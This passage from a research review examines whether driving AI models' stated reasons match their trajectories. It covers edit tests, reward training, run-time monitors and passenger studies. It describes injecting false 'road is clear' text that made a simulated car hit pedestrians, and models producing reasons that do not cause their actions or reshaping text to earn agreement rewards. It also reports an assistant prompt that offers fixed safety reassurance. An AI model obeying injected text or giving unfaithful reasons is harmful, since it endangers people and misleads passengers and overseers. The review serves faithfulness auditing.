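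Road curvature could hide a small nudge within the lane when the test compares the model's sentence with the car's endpoint. A car that travels a distance L round a bend of radius R ends about L²/2R to the side of its original heading. After 60 metres on a bend of radius 500 metres, that is 3.6 metres, even if the car stays in the middle of its lane. If the road bends right and the car nudges half a metre left, it still ends 3.1 metres to the right, so the comparison counts a correct sentence as false. It can also miscount a nudge on a straight road if the car has returned to the middle of the lane by the end.

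*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives a real example from Alpamayo-1.5. The model wrote that it would nudge left round a rubbish bin, but its trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the original heading because the lane bent right. Relative to the middle of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, a leftward nudge of 1.5 metres.

In the same study, people compared reasons and trajectories with the road layout in view. They first set aside reasons that did not fit the scene, were unsafe or made no sense, which left 100 of 150. The trajectory carried out the stated manoeuvre in 74 of those. This result cannot replace the 46% figure, because it includes manoeuvres such as stopping and staying in lane, and one person labelled most of the cases. Still, it suggests that Alpamayo-1.5's sentences describe its driving much better than chance.

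The direction test is more informative for AutoVLA. On DriveLM, the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were 7.06 metres apart, about two lane widths. Many of those cases were probably turns, which are large enough to make the endpoint's sign meaningful.

*dVLM-AD* (2025) reports that some driving models that generate their output one token at a time wrote that the car would stop or slow down but produced trajectories that sped up. Curvature cannot explain this mismatch. The paper also found that statements about speed matched the trajectory less well than statements about direction.

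### Whether the car should ignore a false reason

Most edits that change the text's meaning also make it false. If the edited text says a pedestrian is crossing but the cameras show an empty road, a safe vehicle should give more weight to the cameras. A small response to a false reason could therefore be a sign of good design, and would not show that the text is useless on ordinary drives.

In experiments at Uber AV Labs, the camera images outweighed the written reasons in some scenes but not in others. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasons Alpamayo-1.5 wrote as it drove in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, they repeatedly inserted a reason to brake for a car that was not there. In a single plan, this shortened the distance covered in two seconds by 0.39 metres. The effect accumulated during continuous driving because each plan started from the slower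 speed the last one had produced, and after 5.9 seconds the car was 20.1 metres behind its normal run.

The researchers then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the way was clear and the car should accelerate. Without this text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the text made no difference. The text overrode the cameras only when the obstacle was hard to see. Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on real footage and its vision probably works less well in CARLA, so Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as upper bounds.

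The objection is partly right. A test that uses only false reasons underestimates how much the text matters when the camera images are ambiguous. But if the model can use the images to override the sentence, they contain enough information to choose a trajectory without it. When the sentence and the images agree, as they usually do, nobody can tell from the result which one was responsible. The earlier example of the cone and the van had the same problem, because either might have been enough to make the car brake.

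Deleting the written reason tests whether the model uses it, without adding a sentence that contradicts the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, deletion moved the trajectory only 5 millimetres more than rewording did. A false sentence can push this model off course, but its own sentences seem to have little effect on its driving. This is good evidence but not proof, because missing text is also unusual input for the network.

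An explanation can be true even if writing it had no effect on the driving. If a pedestrian caused both the sentence and the slowing, "slowing for a pedestrian" correctly identifies the cause. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, that faithful reasoning must reflect the model's internal decision process. A passenger may not need explanations to meet that standard. But if the model produces the sentence and the action separately, nothing in it ensures that they match, so a team needs object-removal tests to find out how often the sentence is right.

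### When text moves the car for the wrong reason

The text can also affect the trajectory for reasons unrelated to its meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues gave ORION handwritten reasons to brake, it did not brake more than usual. The only handwritten text that made it brake more was an instruction to accelerate. They then took a passage that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout another drive. This shortened the planned distance in 81.9% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the passage's words into nonsense gave almost the same figures, 81.4% and 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the distance by nearly twice as much, 0.846 metres.

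ORION's trajectories nevertheless agreed well with its text. In the same study, its stated and actual speed changes were compatible in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance to the obstacle. Alpamayo-1.5 did worse, with compatibility falling to 13% as it approached a stopped car. By then it was already moving very slowly, but its text still called for slowing down. Although shuffling ORION's reasons made no difference, anyone who judged the models by agreement would have trusted those reasons more than Alpamayo-1.5's.

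Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *GridDriver*, found a different fault in a small VLA developed at Munich University of Applied Sciences. The model can write its explanation before or after the plan, and in these tests it wrote the explanation first. The researchers edited that explanation and measured how much the length of the three-second plan changed. The figures below are for the version that receives the car's speed and other motion data directly.

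| Text inserted | Actual scene | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a pedestrian | Pedestrian present | −0.46 m |
| Warning about a pedestrian | No pedestrian | −0.49 m |
| Road ahead is free | Road free | +0.64 m |
| Road ahead is free | Road blocked | +0.55 m |
| Generic text | Car stopped | +0.96 m |

Warnings shorten the plan and an all-clear lengthens it, so the meaning of the text clearly matters. But the effects are nearly the same whether the text is true or false, so the model does little to check it against the scene. When the car was stopped, generic text had the largest effect. The researchers suspect that the model associates any explanation with starting to move, because sentences in its training data often follow a cue to go.

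This model would pass a test that checked only whether the text affects the trajectory. But in the second row, a module that reported "slowing for a pedestrian" would describe the model's text correctly even though there was no pedestrian. Winter and colleagues themselves warn that the explanations may not represent the driving decisions faithfully.

The results also do not apply to the explanations that people hear in the research vehicle. There the model writes its explanation after the plan, so the sentence cannot have influenced the trajectory it describes. A team has to test the arrangement that it will actually put in the car. (The model only displayed its plans on the road and did not steer.)

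### Training models with and without reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, built a dataset of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning, and trained versions of the same model with different parts of the input or output missing. They tested each version on 14 types of scenario, first by comparing its plans with recorded driving and then by letting the plans control a simulated car. The scores below are out of 100, for plans three seconds long.

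| Version | Compared with recordings | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route data, written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Motion and route data only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, no motion or route data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

Training the model to write reasons made no difference to its driving scores, and neither did giving it images. A version that received only text about the car's speed, recent path and route scored as well as the full version. Song and colleagues therefore propose the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, that these models plan mainly by extending the car's recent motion and that the reasoning is a by-product that does not cause the plan.

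They supported this by changing the inputs of trained models. In one test they kept the images the same but mirrored the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The plan then switched sides, while the written reasoning still described the scene correctly. In every output they inspected from one model, the reasoning and the plan contradicted each other. In another test they replaced the decision in the written text with an incompatible one from a different scene. The scores barely changed, at 92.39 and 92.17.

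However, the text can shift a trajectory by half a metre without changing its score, so the replacement test might have missed effects as large as those Manalu and colleagues found. They add that comparing models trained with and without reasoning shows whether such training improves driving, but not whether a particular model uses what it writes.

The blind model succeeds partly because, over three seconds, continuing as before is usually close to what the human driver did, so images and reasoning can add little. A model could learn from such data to ignore its reasoning and still need it when a child runs into the road. The evidence for the hypothesis is strongest for models that receive their recent motion as text and learn from ordinary driving.

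If motion data crowd out the text, giving a planner those data directly should weaken the effect of editing the explanation. Winter and colleagues' results were mixed. Pedestrian warnings shortened the plan by 0.48 metres with the motion data and 0.75 metres without them, but the all-clear message had a larger effect with the data, 0.60 metres against 0.31. This is only a rough check, because both versions of the planner also receive some motion information through their vision system.

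### Where the audits disagree

The findings on ORION largely agree. Manalu and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both found that the meaning of the model's text has little effect on its driving.

Manalu and colleagues call the link between Alpamayo-1.5's text and its driving weak, while Nguyen and colleagues call it strong. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured it. Manalu and colleagues used real footage like the model's training data and compared the text's effect on single plans with the effect of blanking the cameras. Nguyen and colleagues let small effects build up over several seconds in a simulator, where the model's vision was probably poorer. Both teams found that changing the meaning of the text changes the trajectory.

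Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found no effect. They used one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light, and gave Alpamayo-1.5 five false reasons, including an emergency stop and turns in both directions. The planned trajectories were nearly identical. The cameras had a clear view of an open junction, so the images could have outweighed the text, as they did for the stopped car in CARLA. But the text still had no effect when the researchers hid both the images and the car's motion from the model, leaving it with little other information. This result is hard to reconcile with the other two studies. One possible explanation is that the edited text never reached the network that produces the trajectory.

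Chembu and colleagues' larger experiment covered 13 models and 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes. Models that answered more questions correctly did not produce more accurate trajectories (the correlation was −0.1), so a team cannot infer good driving from good answers, or the reverse. The experiment does not show whether any one model uses its own reasons, because it compares models with each other.

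It is also unclear why Alpamayo-1.5 responds to its text more than Alpamayo-R1 does. Nguyen and colleagues measured effects three to five times smaller in the older model, and credit the newer model's reward training, which was meant to make its text and actions agree. Manalu and colleagues describe this training as the only difference between the two models. But Nguyen and colleagues also list a stronger language model and more training data, either of which might have contributed. None of these audits tested Alpamayo 2 Super, a further successor that NVIDIA released in August 2026.

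### A test that would settle more

A team testing its own VLA can avoid most of these problems. It should first confirm that edited text reaches the trajectory network. The team can do this by replacing the network's stored values for the sentence with random numbers and checking whether the trajectory changes. Feeding the original sentence back in is not enough, because the trajectory would also stay the same if the connection were broken. If the random numbers don't change the trajectory, either the edit is not getting through or the network does not use the text, and an engineer should trace the connection before drawing conclusions.

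The edits should include changes between choices that are both consistent with the camera images. For example, when a delivery van blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is empty, the car can safely wait behind the van or pass it. If the team changes "wait" to "pass" and the car passes, the text has affected its choice. If the car still waits, a conflict between the edited text and the camera images can't explain the result. The team should count how often the car carries out the new manoeuvre and measure how far it moves sideways from the middle of the lane.

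The team should combine these edits with the object-removal check from the previous section and interpret the results together, because the two kinds of test measure different things.

| | Removing the named object changes the driving | Removing it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Editing the reason changes the driving** | The text affects the decision and names a real cause | The text affects the decision, but the car would have driven the same way without the object |
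| **Editing the reason does not** | The object is a real cause, although the text played no part | Nothing supports the stated reason |

A module could show passengers reasons from the left-hand column, for the kinds of manoeuvre the team has tested. The top right-hand case needs an engineer's attention first, because a mistaken sentence could change how the car drives.

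## Training and checking models so that reasons and actions agree

If a VLA fails the tests in the previous section, its developers can retrain it, redesign it so that the written decision controls the planner, or check each sentence before anyone sees it. All of these can make the text and the driving agree more often, which is useful but doesn't make the stated reason the cause of the driving.

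### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

Gammelli, Pavone, Foutter, Cercola and others distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, so better driving doesn't show that the explanations are true.

*Alpamayo-R1* reports that training a small version of the model to write reasons cut its displacement error in difficult scenes from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. Ghosh and colleagues raised the driving score of their planner LAD from 68.9 to 70.8 by adding a language model and training it on questions and answers about driving. They infer that the planner attends to its written reasoning. But such training may only teach a network to detect useful things in the scene, which would help even if the planner did not use the sentences.

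Gammelli and Pavone's team looked for a link between better reasons and better driving in two versions of Alpamayo, one trained only by imitation and one also refined with rewards. An annotator compared the versions' reasons in 200 scenes, and the researchers checked which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's. The refined version reduced sideways error most reliably in scenes where its reasons were better. But it also reduced the error in scenes where neither version's reasons fitted what the camera showed, and in some where the imitation-only version's reasons were better, so rewards can improve the driving without improving the explanations. The comparison doesn't show whether either version uses its reasons, because nobody edited the reasons to see if the trajectory changed. The 200 scenes were also divided into six categories, which leaves few in each.

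### Five checks on a chain of reasoning

The researchers then trained a model of their own, whose reasoning has separate steps that they can check. It describes the scene, justifies what it will do, and names a manoeuvre, with one label for speed and one for direction. It then outputs 24 points covering six seconds. In a fully faithful model, each step would depend only on the one before it:

camera images → scene description → justification → manoeuvre → trajectory.

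The team applies five yes-or-no checks to this chain. The failures below are invented.

| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The description fits the images | It mentions a cyclist who is not there |
| The justification follows from the description | It gives way to a van that the description says is parked |
| The manoeuvre follows from the justification | The justification calls for a stop, but the label is "set speed tracking" |
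| The trajectory carries out the manoeuvre | The label is "stop", but the car holds its speed |
| The trajectory carries out the justification | The justification promises a full stop, but the car only slows |

The last check closes a loophole. The label "yield" covers both slowing and stopping, so it can fit a justification that promises a stop and a trajectory that merely slows. Each check R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the overall score is their product:

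consistency = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅.

A single failed check makes the score zero. The researchers prove that a faithful model always scores 1 as long as the checks themselves make no mistakes, so a failed check is evidence against faithfulness. However, an unfaithful model can also score 1. Suppose a car slows because of brake lights ahead, but the model's explanation accurately describes a cyclist who is also there and gives the cyclist as the reason for slowing. Each step is consistent with the next, so the score is 1 even though the cyclist had no effect.

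The definition of a faithful model is also too strict for a practical planner. A trajectory that depended only on the labels "yield" and "lane keeping" could not follow a bend, because the labels contain no information about the road's shape. The team's model has access to the camera images at every step, so its trajectory can still be based on them instead of the text.

### Pinocchio, a critic used as a reward

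Running these checks by hand would be too slow for training, so the team built a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that estimates the probability c that each check passes. The team trained it on 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, many of which contained deliberate contradictions. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority vote of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the check and excluding ties. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on consistent and inconsistent examples) ranged from 78% to 94%.

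In simplified form, the training reward for the driving model is

reward = −(displacement error) + log c₁ + log c₂ + log c₃ + log c₄ + log c₅.

The logarithms penalize clear failures heavily. A check with c = 0.9 adds a penalty of about 0.1, and one with c = 0.1 adds 2.3. Fixing one step also lowers the total penalty even if another step still fails, which would not happen with the all-or-nothing product.

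The team trained several versions on about 100,000 American driving scenes and tested them on about 20,000 German ones. Gemini judged the consistency.

| Training | Passes all checks | Description fits images | Trajectory fits justification | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
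| Reward for matching reference reasons | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% | 4.28 m |
| Reward from Pinocchio and accurate trajectories | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

The paper reports these results as 4% and 18% improvements in faithfulness, but the figures are percentage-point differences in consistency from the table's third and second rows, respectively. It says trajectory error rose by about 5%, although the table's figures give 3.7%. Pinocchio helped most with agreement between the text and the trajectory. The version trained to match reference reasons described the scene better, which matters just as much to a passenger. Even with Pinocchio, 39% of the outputs failed at least one check.

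Using Gemini as the judge weakens the comparison. Pinocchio was trained on Gemini's labels, so the model trained to score well with Pinocchio may also have learned to produce outputs that Gemini wrongly rates highly. This could explain part of the four-point lead. Human annotators who did not know which model produced each output could show whether it does.

Gemini's instructions also let vague justifications pass. "Proceeding with care", for example, is compatible with almost any trajectory, so a model could raise its score by producing vaguer justifications. A team that uses this kind of reward should also track how many justifications contain a claim specific enough to be false.

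The claim about rare events rests on very few cases. The researchers used Gemini to paint hazards, such as a fire in the road or a falling cyclist, into 66 German scenes. They then counted how often a model both recognised the hazard and planned a suitable response because of it. The Pinocchio-trained model did so in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6% (about three), which is the reported 1.6-fold improvement. The difference is larger for trajectories alone, which were suitable in 31.8% of scenes for the Pinocchio-trained model and 15.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. The two models also differ in ways other than the use of Pinocchio. The researchers themselves treat the result as only directional, and they never tested the model controlling a car, even in simulation.

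### Rewarding agreement directly

NVIDIA used a simpler reward for Alpamayo-R1. A program converts the trajectory into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the text, and compares the two. The reward is 1 if they match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the text. *Alpamayo-R1* gives results for a small version of the model.

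| Rewards used | Reasoning grade (out of 5) | Agreement score | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Reasoning quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Reasoning quality and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

The second row shows that rewarding good explanations alone improved the explanations but made them match the driving less well. A team building an explanation module would have missed that decline, and seen only progress, if it measured just the quality of the text.

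Adding the agreement reward restored the match between the model's reasons and actions, but the reward depends on the accuracy of the program that computes it. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the matching procedure from NVIDIA's description and compared it with human judgements of 100 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5. It caught 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matching pairs. Their version may differ from the original, but if NVIDIA's program makes similar errors, training sometimes rewarded the model when its actions contradicted its reasons.

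A model can earn the reward either by changing its trajectory to follow its text or by changing its text to describe a trajectory it would have produced anyway. The second change gives passengers a more accurate account of what the car is doing, but not of why. Training only encourages agreement, and nothing enforces it once the car is on the road.

### Making the decision bind the planner

A stronger method gives the stated decision to the planner as an instruction. In *Commit2Drive*, the language part of the model chooses whether the vehicle should stop, slow down, keep its speed or accelerate, and adds a target such as stopping within 16 metres. A learned table converts this commitment into a code, which the planner receives along with its own information about the scene. A fixed rule can recover the decision from any planned trajectory. For example, a trajectory counts as "stop" if the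 planned speed after three seconds is below 0.5 metres a second.

A planner that is given the code can still learn to ignore it. In ordinary recordings, each scene comes with only one decision, so the scene alone is enough to predict the right trajectory. The researchers therefore created alternative trajectories by keeping the driver's path and changing the speed along it, and used only those that avoided collisions and obeyed a few traffic rules. When the same scene has several correct trajectories, the planner needs the code to select which one to produce.

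On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's stated decision contradicted its planned trajectory in 1.8% of frames, compared with 83.5% for MindDrive, the model it builds on. When the researchers forced a different decision, Commit2Drive's trajectory followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27–30% for MindDrive. This is an edit test like those in the previous section, and it is good evidence that the decision controls the planned speed. The alternative trajectories mattered most. In a separate comparison, removing them raised contradictions from 2% to 25%. Tying the trajectory to the decision did not make the driving worse, since Commit2Drive scored 78.5 in simulation and MindDrive scored 73.2 on the same hardware.

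According to the paper, this consistency is learned and not guaranteed. Its fixed rule could catch the remaining contradictions as the car drives, but the reported system doesn't use it for that. The method also covers only speed, so it doesn't constrain lane choice.

A commitment contains only a speed choice and a target, so it binds the planner to a decision but not to a reason. The module's statement to a passenger that the car plans to slow to four metres a second is therefore well supported. Adding "because of the pedestrian" requires separate evidence that the pedestrian led to the decision. A concept layer is meant to supply such evidence by passing named features of the scene to the planner.

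Even an accurate statement of the plan can be a poor prediction of the car's motion. Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from what the car then did in 52.4% of frames, because the model plans again at every step. A car that announces a stop at a red light may accelerate a second later when the light changes. In SimLingo, another driving model, the stated decision differed more often from the plan (49.3% of frames) than from the later motion (21.0%). A module should therefore present the decision as the current plan, and could wait until the decision has lasted about a second before announcing it.

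### Checking each sentence as the car drives

A run-time monitor compares the text with the trajectory after the model has produced both. Yu and colleagues tested several monitors on the same 100 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5. The better monitors use a language model as the judge and give it the car's position relative to the lane, so it does not mistake a bend for a lane change.

A module could withhold every sentence that the monitor flags. The table works out the effect from their results.

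| Monitor | Typical time per check | Sentences withheld | Mismatches among those shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Rule matching | 0.002 s | 22 of 100 | 17 of 78 |
| Jev 1.14, a model that picks an answer without writing text | 0.1 s | 45 of 100 | 3 of 55 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 28 of 100 | 5 of 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not measured | 25 of 100 | 5 of 75 |

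Opus 5.5 reduces the share of mismatched sentences from 26% to about 7%, but it withholds a quarter of all sentences, including four that were correct. Jev is fast enough to check nearly every plan, but it withholds almost half of the sentences. None of these judges guarantees that a displayed sentence matches the plan. A fixed rule like Commit2Drive's could guarantee that no displayed speed decision contradicts the current plan, if the module withheld every sentence that failed the rule.

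The monitors don't check whether the reason fits the scene. Of the 50 examples that Yu and colleagues had set aside as unreliable, 43 misdescribed what was there. In one case the model kept its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. A trajectory can match such a sentence perfectly. The text was also less reliable for lane changes (16 of 42 cases) than for following another vehicle (40 of 52). A team could start by showing reasons for following but not for lane changes.

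Nobody knows whether a car would be safer if it changed its driving in response to the alarms, because Yu and colleagues tested the monitors only on recorded outputs. Mismatches are a warning sign, since 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. But with Opus 5.5 as the judge, 18 of the 25 alarms concerned safe trajectories. If the car braked at every alarm, most of the braking would be unnecessary and some of it dangerous.

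When the text and the trajectory seem to conflict, withholding the text is safer than picking a trajectory that fits it, because the passenger then loses only an explanation if the alarm is false. Yu and colleagues describe a robot-arm system that does fit actions to text. It simulates several possible actions and chooses the one whose outcome suits its written plan. In a car, however, the text may be the part that is wrong. When MindDrive's decision and trajectory conflicted on recorded drives, *Commit2Drive* found the decision wrong in 71% of cases and the trajectory wrong in 13%.

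### What there is time to say

A model has to write any text meant to influence the trajectory before it produces the trajectory, so the car waits while the model generates tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ghosh and colleagues measured this delay for LAD on a single graphics card.

| Text before the plan | Time per plan | Extra distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 ms | None |
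| Up to 10 tokens | 102 ms | 0.8 m |
| Up to 40 tokens | 222 ms | 2.5 m |

A common target is ten plans a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each. LAD can only just generate ten tokens in that time, enough for "slowing for the cyclist ahead on the right" but not for explaining why the car didn't overtake. Faster hardware and software allow longer explanations. On a newer graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 spends 70 milliseconds of its 99-millisecond cycle writing 40 tokens, which is enough for a sentence or two but still not for an account of the alternatives.

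LAD can also skip the text and plan immediately, which is useful in an emergency. However, these plans are likely to include the sudden manoeuvres that passengers most want explained. Any explanation LAD adds afterwards is post hoc, so the module should record whether the text came before or after each plan.

Passengers don't need ten explanations a second, so longer ones can come after the manoeuvre. A check by DeepSeek usually finished within the five seconds that the example specification allows for explaining hard braking, although one in twenty checks took more than 12 seconds. Late answers can go into the trip record.

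## Explaining the drive to passengers

An accurate explanation may still not help a passenger if it comes at the wrong moment, contains too much detail, or frightens someone who cannot act on it. An empty or false message can be comforting. Robotaxi companies therefore have to decide how much to tell passengers about the driving. Waymo has chosen not to give its voice assistant access to the driving data.

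### Waymo's Gemini assistant

In July 2026, Waymo announced an assistant based on Google's Gemini language model for the Ojai, its purpose-built robotaxi van. By 19 August the van was open to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Riders can press an icon on the screen and ask for cooler air, a nearby coffee shop or details of the journey.

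Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes the assistant as independent of the Waymo Driver, the company's driving system. The assistant has no real-time driving data and cannot control the van's movement or route, though it can pass on a rider's request to pull over. Without that data, it has no basis for answering a rider who asks why the van braked hard.

An earlier, unreleased version had instructions for such questions. The researcher Jane Manchun Wong found them in the code of Waymo's phone app, as *Waymo is testing Gemini as an in-car AI assistant in its robotaxis* (Bellan, 2025) reported in December 2025. According to Wong's *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here’s the System Prompt*, the assistant was never to explain, confirm, deny or comment on what the driving system was doing. It had to give a general statement about safety instead, and direct complaints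 to the app. If a rider merely sounded nervous, for example because something seemed close, the assistant was to acknowledge the feeling and then assure them that the Waymo Driver sees all around the vehicle and keeps a safe distance by design.

This second reply is hard to reconcile with the ban on commenting. A rider who has just said that a lorry looked close will take the reply as an answer about the lorry, but the assistant would give the same reply whether the gap was two metres or twenty centimetres.

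The released version may follow different instructions. For example, the older version directed riders to an on-screen button if they wanted to stop, while the new one can pass on the request itself. A Waymo spokesperson also said at the time that features under test might never reach riders.

Passengers can learn more about the driving from the screens. The instructions Wong found mention a three-dimensional view of what the car perceives, a map and an arrival time. Tesla has a comparable display, and *From Black Box to Transparency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions that carmakers such as Tesla have used a video-game engine to make these views more realistic. At least one of the Chinese robotaxis in Deng and He's study also showed the car ahead on its screen. A display of detected objects lets passengers check that the car has noticed a cyclist, but it doesn't show which object made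 the car brake.

### The case for and against the separation

Waymo's post gives no reason for keeping the assistant separate, but there are several good ones. Speech recognition makes mistakes, so an assistant that could steer would sometimes act on misheard words. The separation also lets Waymo change the assistant without showing again that the van drives safely. And declining to explain hard braking is better than giving passengers a guess about why the planner braked, which could mislead them.

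The first two arguments support withholding control but not information. Engineers could have the driving system write selected facts to a record that the assistant can read but not change. They could start with facts that involve no claim about the planner's reasons, such as that the van has been stationary for four minutes, that the emergency braking system activated, or that support staff are looking at the problem. A rider stuck behind another robotaxi would find these facts more useful than a statement about safety.

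The third argument is stronger, but it applies only while the driving system has no tested reasons to pass on. Agents Lab's *Cars that Explain* describes what a fuller connection might offer. A car stops abruptly, and a passenger who saw nothing asks why. The system shows a recording of a small child chasing a ball towards the car, with an arrow pointing to where they would have collided. The recording would be useful even if nobody had established why the car stopped, because the passenger could see that the child was there.

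### A design that decides when to explain

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* takes the opposite approach to Waymo's by giving language models a summary of the car's state and surroundings. The simulated car has one driving network for speed, another for comfort, and three language-model modules. The first module turns the passenger's request into "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and asks the passenger to confirm it. The second decides when to explain, and the third writes a sentence or two giving the most safety-relevant reason from the car's surroundings, in a friendly and reassuring tone.

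The first module interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly. It mistook the other, a request to stop, for a request for a more comfortable ride. A passenger could correct this at the confirmation step, but someone who urgently needed to get out would lose several seconds. A physical or on-screen stop button avoids the problem.

The third module's explanations of why the car acted are guesses, and they can be wrong even in an example that the paper presents as showing them at their most effective. The passenger had asked for comfort, and the car accelerated quite strongly. The module's explanation was that the car was merging smoothly with the traffic ahead. But the simulated road had only one lane in each direction and the car could not change lanes, so it had nowhere to merge. At best, it was catching up with the vehicle in front.

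A check would have been easy in this design. The driving network receives only eight numbers, including the passenger's command, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the colour of the next traffic light, and chooses one of seven changes in speed. To find out whether a red light made the car slow down, a program can change the light's colour from red to green in the input and run the network again. It could do the same for each nearby object before the module names one.

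The researchers tested the system only in simulation and judged the explanations themselves, so there is no evidence yet of how passengers would react. They noticed that explanations of small speed changes added little.

### Comfort, trust and calibrated trust

Studies that involve people usually ask how comfortable they feel or how much they trust the car. Both answers matter to a company that wants repeat customers, but neither shows whether the trust is deserved. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the vehicle is, so a good explanation will sometimes reduce trust.

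Suppose people rate their trust in two cars from 0 to 10. One car is reliable and the other is not, but the difference is hard to feel from the back seat. The ratings below are invented.

| Message | Trust in the reliable car | Trust in the unreliable car | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| "Your safety is our priority" | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Specific reports of what the car detects | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

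The slogan produces the most trust on average and the specific reports the least, but only the people who get the reports can tell the cars apart. An experiment that used a single car or reported only the average would favour the slogan.

Measuring calibration therefore requires an experiment that varies how well the car drives. The two main studies of wrong explanations kept the driving safe throughout, so they isolate the effect of the explanations but provide little evidence on whether people would recognise a dangerous car.

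### What wrong explanations do

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine situations three times, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. When the car slowed for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was that it was braking for a pedestrian. Another version gave the right action but the wrong reason, that the car was braking for a cyclist. In the third, both were wrong: the car was said to be merging right because of a cyclist. The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10, except for the second row, which gives the share of answers in which people would rely on the car rather than take control.

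| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The last row is the most striking because the driving was identical. People may have reasonably thought that a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might drive badly another time. When the explanation also got the action wrong, satisfaction and confidence fell further if the stated action would have caused a crash.

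The study probably exaggerates the effect of a single mistake. Participants saw each situation three times with conflicting explanations and gave their ratings straight afterwards, so the errors were hard to miss. Their average age was under 24, and they watched videos instead of riding in a car. Every version included an explanation, so the results show that accurate explanations are better than wrong ones, but not that they are better than no explanation.

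In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Oxford used a more immersive setting. Thirty-nine people wore virtual-reality headsets for three simulated rides of about four minutes each, with spoken explanations. On one ride the explanations were vague, using "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van and "traffic sign" for a traffic light of any colour. On the other two they were specific, but some contained perception errors, such as calling a car a van. One of these rides had errors in 1 of 22 explanations and the other in 12 of 24. The errors never affected the driving. Participants could not take control, but they could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. The other ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

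| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Frequent errors clearly made people more anxious. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking that the car was making the right decisions. The ratings for vague explanations and for specific ones with a single error are almost the same (4.89 and 4.93), so the results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe.

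This near-tie shows how vague wording can hide perception errors. Because "vehicle" is correct for a car, a van or a bicycle, a driverless car that confused the three half the time would give the same vague explanations as one that never did. Passengers in the error-prone car would have no reason to feel less safe. The specific explanations did lower the ratings as perception got worse, which is what calibrated trust requires. It is less clear how far trust should fall, since even the car with many errors drove safely.

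### Reassurance that is not true

In both studies, people could see the mistakes through the windscreen. They could not have noticed that an explanation gave the wrong cause if the object it named was really there. Passengers won't give a lower rating for a mistake they can't detect, so a company that tunes its explanations to passenger ratings will remove the visible errors and may leave the hidden ones. It might add more hidden errors if the false reasons sound better.

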